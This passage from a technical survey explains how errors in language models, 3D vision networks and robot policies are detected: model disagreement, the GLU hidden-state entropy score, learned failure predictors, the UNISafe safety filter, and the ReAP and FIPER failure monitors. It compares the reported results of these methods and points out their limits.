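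Questions with two options avoid this gap, because two models that both choose wrongly must give the same wrong answer. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 500 everyday questions that each offer one option that is tempting but wrong and one that works. In their motivating example, a person wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Hu and colleagues report that many models recommend walking, although the person needs to bring the car to have it washed.

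On the 500 questions, DeepSeek made 182 mistakes, Claude 81, GPT 44 and Gemini 18. All four can therefore have made the same mistake on at most 18 questions. Gemini must have been right on at least 164 of the questions DeepSeek got wrong, but Claude could have been wrong on as many as 81 of them. The actual overlap could be far smaller, but it can't be calculated from these totals.

Hu and colleagues also suggest why models might share such errors. In their theory, a question activates two associations from the training text, such as "short distance, so walk" and "car wash, so bring the car". The odds of the wrong answer against the right one are at least roughly the ratio of the two associations' frequencies. At 19 to 1, the model answers wrongly 95% of the time and has a self-similarity of about 0.9. A second model trained on text with similar frequencies would make the same error, so both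 the uncertainty estimated from self-consistency and the disagreement between the models would be low. The theory is best read as a hypothesis because it assumes that the rest of the question does not shift these odds, which is much of what it is meant to explain.

If language models repeat the same wrong answer because they share training data, a pool should contain models trained on different data, not just models with different names. Web search or a calculator may be a better second signal than another language model, because the tool's errors come from a different source.

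### A second signal from inside the model

Some developers have no suitable second model, or can't send their users' questions to one. *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (Medina, Isufaj and colleagues, 2026) takes both signals from a single answer. The first is the model's uncertainty about each token. The second comes from the hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes for each token before it produces the next one.

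The idea is that hidden states stay close to a few directions while a model recalls a fact it has learned well, and spread over many directions while it makes something up. For an answer of $T$ tokens, let $\mathbf{H}$ be the matrix with one hidden state per row, and let $\mathbf{K} = \mathbf{H}\mathbf{H}^{\top}$, which contains the inner product of every pair of hidden states. The spread is

$$S_2 = -\log \frac{\lVert \mathbf{K} \rVert_F^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\mathbf{K})^2},$$

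where $\lVert \mathbf{K} \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of all squared entries and $\mathrm{tr}(\mathbf{K})$ is the sum of the diagonal.

If four hidden states of length 1 all point the same way, every entry of $\mathbf{K}$ is 1, the fraction is 16/16 and the spread is 0. If they are all at right angles to each other, only the diagonal entries are 1, the fraction is 4/16 and the spread is $\log 4$, the highest possible value. Dividing by $\log T$ puts the spread between 0 and 1, and averaging over the network's layers gives $\tilde{S}$.

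The token score $R$ multiplies two quantities, the entropy of the next-token probabilities and a measure of how weakly the network's raw outputs support the leading candidates. It averages this product over the most uncertain tokens of the answer. The combined score, called GLU, is

$$\text{GLU} = (1 + \tilde{S})\,R.$$

(Medina and colleagues put a minus sign in front, so that low values are suspicious.)

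The factor $1 + \tilde{S}$ lies between 1 and 2, so the hidden states can at most double the token score. An answer with $R = 0.05$ and a wide spread of 0.9 gets 0.095, while one with $R = 0.20$ and a narrow spread of 0.1 gets 0.22, so the second still looks more suspicious. GLU can reorder two answers only if their token scores differ by less than a factor of two, which limits how well it can catch errors with very confident tokens. The confident failure that Medina and colleagues highlight had a token entropy below the median but not near zero.

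They tested GLU on three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and six sets of questions. It had the best or joint best AUROC in 13 of 18 settings, but that count compares it with only two other scores. The averages over all 18 settings include more rivals:

| Score | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| GLU | 0.676 |
| Average log-probability of the tokens | 0.655 |
| The model's own judgement of whether its answer is true | 0.654 |
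| RAUQ, based on attention patterns | 0.648 |
| Sum instead of product | 0.621 |
| LogTokU, an earlier token score | 0.574 |

The gain over the plain log-probability, which needs no hidden states, is 0.021. On long-form answers, GLU was worse than chance for two of the three models, with AUROCs of 0.496 and 0.358.

Medina and colleagues conclude from the fifth row that multiplying the signals is better than adding them. But in their printed formula for the sum, a wide spread raises the score and uncertain tokens lower it, so the signals offset each other. If the experiment used that formula, the comparison is not a fair test of addition.

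GLU and disagreement between models suit different situations. GLU takes only one pass through one model, but it requires access to the model's hidden states, which commercial services usually do not provide. Disagreement can be measured from text alone, though it requires answers from several models. None of the studies here compares the two on the same answers, and their AUROCs come from different models and questions.

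Neither signal would detect a false claim that is common in the training text. Other models would repeat it, and by the reasoning behind GLU, a well-learned falsehood should produce hidden states as compact as those of a well-learned fact.

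## Predictors trained on past failures

A failure predictor can catch errors that several models share, because it learns from true answers during training. To build one, an engineer runs the main model on held-out cases, labels each result a success or a failure, and trains a second model to predict that label from the inputs or the main model's internal features. The second model then estimates the probability of failure for each new case without the true answer.

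The language model whose confidence was always 0.8 made 25 errors in 500 answers about famous people and 175 errors in 500 answers about obscure people. A failure predictor that can tell the two groups apart therefore learns failure probabilities of 5% and 35%. If the model answers only the questions about famous people, its error rate falls from 20% to 5%.

Training a predictor on past failures works for systematic errors, which recur on similar inputs. The predictor can't learn a kind of failure that never occurred in its labelled cases, and it can't separate failures from successes that look the same in the inputs or features it uses.

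Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2021), in *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning*, built an early general version called Risk Advisor. It is an ensemble of boosted decision trees that learns which training examples a classifier got wrong. In their illustration, a linear classifier fitted to curved data makes its errors in one region, so the trees can predict them, however closely a set of linear classifiers would agree there. The design draws on Fano's inequality. Write $Z$ for the event that the prediction is wrong and $K$ for the number of classes. Then

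$$H[Y \mid X] \le H[Z \mid X] + P(Z \mid X)\log_2(K - 1).$$

With two classes the last term is zero. If the trees are certain that the classifier is wrong, $H[Z \mid X]$ is correctly zero too, because the correct label must be the other class. The prediction is still wrong even though there is no uncertainty about the outcome. A risk score therefore has to include the probability of failure as well as the uncertainty about it, and Risk Advisor combines the two. One weakness is that it learns from the classifier's errors on its own training data, and there are few such errors if the classifier fits those data closely.

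DEUP (direct epistemic uncertainty prediction) trains a second model to predict the main model's loss. Subtracting an estimate of the noise from this predicted loss gives an estimate of regret, which can include bias, unlike the variance of an ensemble.

### Confident failures of a 3D vision model

VGGT is a network that reconstructs a scene in 3D from ordinary photographs and estimates where each camera stood. It reports a confidence for every 3D point but none for the cameras. In *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?*, Srinivasan and Nordström (2026) tested whether VGGT's internal features reveal wrong camera positions. They used 903 difficult pairs of photographs, such as an aerial and a ground view of the same gate, with about 11 hand-marked matching points per pair. For each point in one photograph, the predicted cameras imply a line in the other on which the matching point should lie.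 A pair counted as a failure if the median distance from the marked points to their lines exceeded 50 pixels, about 5% of the image width. VGGT failed on 34.9% of the pairs.

The failure predictor was a linear probe that averaged the features from a late layer, compressed them to 128 numbers and applied logistic regression. Srinivasan and Nordström always tested it on scene categories missing from its training data. Its AUROC was 0.935, against 0.797 for VGGT's point confidence, which is not an epistemic estimate. A classifier trained on the same labels but given only VGGT's outputs reached 0.777, so the labels alone don't explain the gain.

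They then sorted the pairs into quarters by VGGT's confidence and computed both AUROCs within each quarter. The middle two failure rates below follow from the overall rate and the 12.2% rate in the more confident half.

| Confidence of VGGT | Failure rate | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 64% | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Second quarter | about 51% | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Third quarter | about 18% | 0.64 | 0.92 |
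| Highest quarter | 6% | 0.57 | 0.82 |

Confidence was bound to do worse here than overall, because it varies little within a quarter. The last column matters more because it compares failures with successes at similar confidence, which tests whether the probe adds information. It does, even in the highest quarter. Adding VGGT's confidence scores to the probe, however, left its AUROC at 0.935, so the probe could replace those scores here.

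If a user keeps only the half of the pairs that the probe ranks as safest, about 17 of the roughly 450 accepted pairs are failures (3.8%). Keeping the half with the highest VGGT confidence instead leaves about 56 failures (12.4%).

The useful features appear only where the network combines the two photographs. A probe on the layers that process each photograph separately never exceeded an AUROC of 0.652. In the layers that combine them, it rose from 0.69 to 0.93 within four blocks. The method also worked on a second network, $\pi^3$. Of the half of the pairs where that network was most confident, 27% still failed. On that half, the network's own confidence predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.528, compared with 0.927 for the probe.

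The probe did much worse on a different kind of failure. On ScanNet, a set of indoor photographs, 113 of VGGT's 115 large camera errors had an accurate rotation but a wrong estimate of the direction of the camera's movement. Most of these errors occurred when the two cameras were close together. The probe trained on the hard pairs had an AUROC of 0.442 for the 115 errors, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.636 for VGGT's confidence. A new probe trained on ScanNet reached 0.910, so the features contained the information needed to predict these errors, but training on the hard pairs had not taught the first probe to use it.

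The probe can also miss failures of the kind it was trained on. One pair with an extreme difference in zoom had a median error of 115 pixels, yet its confidence was higher than that of 92% of pairs, and the probe gave it a failure probability of only 0.17.

### A safety filter for known and unfamiliar failures

No one can collect labelled examples of every possible accident before deploying a robot. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore combines two signals. A learned failure margin identifies the kinds of accident in the training data, and a threshold on epistemic uncertainty flags unfamiliar situations. The robot has to avoid situations that either signal flags.

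Their method, UNISafe, has five steps:

1. A world model learns from recorded camera images, actions and failure labels. It compresses each observation into a list of numbers $z$, and a classifier on $z$ gives the failure margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative in a failure.
2. An ensemble of five or ten small networks learns to predict the next $z$ from the current $z$ and the action. Its disagreement $u$ follows the formula for mutual information, but with an entropy that has a closed form for mixtures of Gaussians.
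3. Held-out recordings set the threshold $\epsilon$. With 100 recordings, UNISafe takes the 95th percentile of the disagreement within each and sets $\epsilon$ to the 96th smallest of these values.
4. The two parts form a single margin, $m = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$, where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. It is negative if either part is negative, so the unsafe set is the union of known failures and unfamiliar situations.
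5. Reinforcement learning inside the world model finds the value $V(z) = \min\{m,\ \max_a V(z')\}$, where $z'$ is the state after action $a$. The value is the lowest margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible from now on.

When a person or a policy proposes an action, the filter lets it through if the value of the next state is above a small threshold. Otherwise the robot takes the action with the highest value.

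Suppose a robot is pulling a block out of a tower. Pulling left leads to a state with a margin of 0.5, but every action from there leads to a margin of −0.3, so the value of that state is −0.3. Pulling straight leads to a state with a value of 0.6. The filter blocks the pull to the left even though the tower would still be standing after it.

The uncertainty measure has to cover the action as well as the state. When Seo and colleagues had a world model imagine a car driving into a region missing from its training data, the imagined car jumped to a safe and familiar place. Vakalis's drifting predictions raised the same problem for safety filters. In a simulated driving test with no failures in the training data, a filter that scored only the predicted state kept the car safe in 64% of runs, while one that used the ensemble's disagreement about the transition kept it safe in 97%.

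The threshold in step 3 guarantees only a limit on false alarms. For a new recording from the same source, there is at least a 95% chance that at least 95% of its steps stay below $\epsilon$. Whether an unfamiliar situation exceeds $\epsilon$ depends on how much the ensemble disagrees about it.

| | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar situation** | The failure margin recognises a known kind of accident | The world model or the failure margin is wrong, and the ensemble agrees |
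| **Unfamiliar situation** | The disagreement exceeds $\epsilon$ | The ensemble members extrapolate in the same way |

Better measures of novelty could reduce the number of cases in the lower right cell, but not in the upper right one, where the prediction is wrong in a familiar situation. Seo and colleagues list such errors among the limitations. The failure labels don't identify them either, because they mark fallen towers, not wrong predictions. One remedy would be to train another predictor on the world model's errors. A robot can collect these without accidents because it observes the true next state a moment after each prediction.

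### How much the second part contributed

To measure how much the uncertainty threshold contributed, Seo and colleagues varied the amount of failure data in a simulated driving task. Each training set had 1,000 recordings of expert driving that avoided all danger, plus a varying number of random drives. The table gives the balanced accuracy of the safe/unsafe classification, which is the average of the accuracy on safe states and the accuracy on unsafe states.

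| Random drives | Failure states in the data | Known failures only | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 1.1% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 1.9% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 6.7% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The threshold compensated for most of the missing failure data, and it added nothing once the data covered the dangerous region. But the experiment needed one manual correction. Driving off the edge of the map was unfamiliar but harmless, so Seo and colleagues switched off the penalty there using the car's true position, which a real robot would rarely have.

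In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of three without dropping the top one. Each row below covers 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Unfamiliar situations only | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Union | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Union, with the variance of the predicted means | 54% | 18% | 28% |

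The union had fewer failures than either part alone, although the filter in the third row was trained on half as many recordings. In the last row, a simpler measure of disagreement replaces UNISafe's. Seo and colleagues call it total uncertainty, but under the variance formula it is the epistemic estimate. It gave slightly fewer failures but left many attempts unfinished.

The difference was largest for a real robot playing Jenga, trained on 720 recordings, 90 of which were failures. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower still fell in 82% of the replays with the filter for known failures, and in 8% with the union. Because every sequence had led to a failure, the test doesn't measure how often the filter would interrupt good play.

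### Present failure and future risk

*REAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also trains a detector to recognise failure in the current camera image and a predictor to anticipate it. The detector adds a small trainable part to a fixed image network. The predictor uses the robot's proposed movements to predict the detector's features up to ten steps ahead, then passes them to the detector's last layer. The system, ReAP, raises an alarm if either the detector's or the predictor's score crosses its threshold, and neither score estimates epistemic uncertainty.

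The labels record only whether a whole attempt succeeded. An attempt that ends badly may look normal for most of its length, so Liu and colleagues let the target rise steadily from 0 at the start of a failed attempt to 1 at its end. With a target of 1 throughout, the detector's first alarm came on average 95% of the way through, instead of 45%. (This average counts a missed failure as 100%.)

They tested ReAP on a two-armed robot, with 40 attempts at each of three tasks. The robot did not react to the alarms, so they could score the other monitors on the same recordings. Each cell lists time-weighted accuracy, then balanced accuracy. Time-weighted accuracy gives more credit for detecting a failure earlier. A monitor that never raises an alarm, or always raises one immediately, scores 0.5 on both.

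| Monitor | Signal | Fold cloth | Stack plates | Pick cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | Novelty | 0.566 / 0.664 | 0.597 / 0.721 | 0.608 / 0.695 |
| LogpZO | Novelty | 0.541 / 0.650 | 0.754 / 0.893 | 0.547 / 0.632 |
| SAFE-MLP | Failure predictor on the policy's features | 0.624 / 0.688 | 0.801 / 0.892 | 0.572 / 0.681 |
| ReAP | Two failure predictors | 0.603 / 0.713 | 0.818 / 0.900 | 0.718 / 0.800 |

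ReAP clearly performed best on the cubes, but SAFE-MLP had better time-weighted accuracy on the cloth. There were too few failures on the plates to rank the best monitors. A policy that succeeds 75% of the time fails only about ten times in 40 attempts, and detecting one more of those failures would raise a monitor's balanced accuracy by 0.05.

Liu and colleagues don't give separate real-robot results for ReAP's two halves. They do for simulated attempts with two robot policies, OpenVLA and $\pi_0$. These counts come from one training run and one threshold setting:

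| Alarm rule | OpenVLA: failures caught (of 75) | OpenVLA: false alarms (of 75) | $\pi_0$: failures caught (of 60) | $\pi_0$: false alarms (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 45 | 14 | 47 | 2 |
| Predictor alone | 58 | 13 | 42 | 2 |
| Either | 62 | 21 | 51 | 3 |
| Both | 41 | 6 | 38 | 1 |

For $\pi_0$, the either-alarm rule caught four more failures than the better of its two components alone, with one more false alarm. For OpenVLA, adding the detector to the predictor caught four more failures but raised eight more false alarms, which lowered balanced accuracy from 0.80 to 0.77. The combination still had higher time-weighted accuracy, averaged over all threshold settings (0.701 against 0.683), because its first alarm came earlier. Whether the detector is worth adding on OpenVLA depends on how much an early warning matters.

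### Pairings that need no failure labels

Some monitors don't use failure labels. As Liu and colleagues describe them, FIPER (2025) combines the novelty of the observation with the uncertainty of the planned actions, and Sentinel (2024) combines action uncertainty with a vision-language model used to check whether the task is progressing. Developers can set up these monitors using successful attempts, which are easier to collect.

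Liu and colleagues ran FIPER in all their experiments. On the real robot, it matched ReAP's balanced accuracy on the cubes (0.800) but was near chance on the cloth (0.513). In simulation, how the two compare depends on the measure. Alarm time is the average point of the first alarm as a share of the attempt, with missed failures again counted as 1.

| Policy and tasks | Balanced accuracy, FIPER | Balanced accuracy, ReAP | Alarm time, FIPER | Alarm time, ReAP |
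|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.808 | 0.770 | 0.812 | 0.326 |
| $\pi_0$, LIBERO-10 | 0.866 | 0.865 | 0.518 | 0.395 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, RoboTwin | 0.815 | 0.785 | 0.493 | 0.306 |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 0.597 | 0.779 | 0.590 | 0.592 |

In three of the four settings, FIPER separated failures from successes as well as ReAP did or slightly better, without using any failure labels. Training on the labels mainly made alarms earlier, which matters if someone has to stop the robot before it drops something, but much less if the aim is to sort finished attempts. The OpenVLA row is the least certain, because that policy normally gives one fixed action and Liu and colleagues had to add random sampling to compute FIPER's action uncertainty.

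Pairing two signals without using failure labels doesn't work when both signals fail together. Lee and Har tested versions of FIPER's two components separately on their simulated tasks. On the object tasks with new positions, the novelty score had a balanced accuracy of 0.503 and the action uncertainty 0.499. No rule combining those alarms could therefore have caught many failures without also stopping many successful attempts.

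Liu and colleagues tested only the half of Sentinel that measures how consistent successive action plans are. Its balanced accuracy on the real robot ranged from 0.546 to 0.721. They did not test the other half, a vision-language model, so it is unknown how much that would have added.

### Labels, false alarms and new models

Failure labels are hard to collect in robotics because someone has to let the robot fail. Lee and Har add that collecting failures can be unsafe and that the collected failures may not cover those that occur later. Liu and colleagues tested coverage by training monitors on seven simulated tasks and evaluating them on three others. Most of the benefit of the labels disappeared on the new tasks, where ReAP's time-weighted accuracy was 0.568, against 0.701 when it had trained on all the tasks. The novelty score RND, which needs no failure labels, reached 0.552, a difference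 smaller than the variation in ReAP's results between training runs.

False alarms add up in two ways. The first is over time, because a monitor checks its score many times during an attempt. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, 20 checks give a 64% chance of at least one. Liu and colleagues therefore set thresholds for whole attempts. From successful attempts they compute the average score $\mu_j$ at each point $j$ and a typical deviation $m_j$. For each further successful attempt with scores $s_j$ they record the largest standardised excess,

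$$R = \max_j \frac{s_j - \mu_j}{m_j},$$

and they take a high quantile $q$ of these values. The threshold at point $j$ is $\mu_j + q\,m_j$. On OpenVLA, this raised the detector's balanced accuracy from 0.618 to 0.744 compared with separate thresholds at each point, though the alarms came later.

False alarms also accumulate across signals. Under the either-alarm rule, the combined false alarm rate can be as high as the sum of the two separate rates. On OpenVLA, the detector raised false alarms on 19% of successes, the predictor on 17% and the pair on 28%. A team with a fixed limit on false alarms has to tighten both thresholds when it adds a signal, so it misses some of the extra failures the pair would have caught.

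A failure predictor can also become less accurate when the main model changes, because it learned from the errors of one version. Liu and colleagues trained ReAP on one policy's attempts and used it unchanged on another policy. When trained on OpenVLA and used on $\pi_0$, it had a time-weighted accuracy of 0.746, against 0.780 for a monitor trained on $\pi_0$. When trained on $\pi_0$ and used on OpenVLA, it scored 0.629, against 0.701 for a monitor trained on OpenVLA. ReAP could be transferred because its only inputs are camera images and proposed movements. SAFE-MLP takes 4,096 internal features from OpenVLA and 1,024 from $\pi_0$, so a version trained on one can't accept the other's features. A probe like the one on VGGT would need new training after most updates, since retraining a network can change what each feature represents.

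Improving the main model makes that new training harder. When Srinivasan and Nordström gave VGGT 16 photographs of a landmark at a time instead of two, the share of pairs with a rotation error above 5 degrees fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. Neither the probe nor VGGT's own confidence was clearly better than the other at ranking the few remaining failures. To collect 100 new failures for training, a team would need to label about 2,800 pairs at the old failure rate and about 33,000 at the new one.
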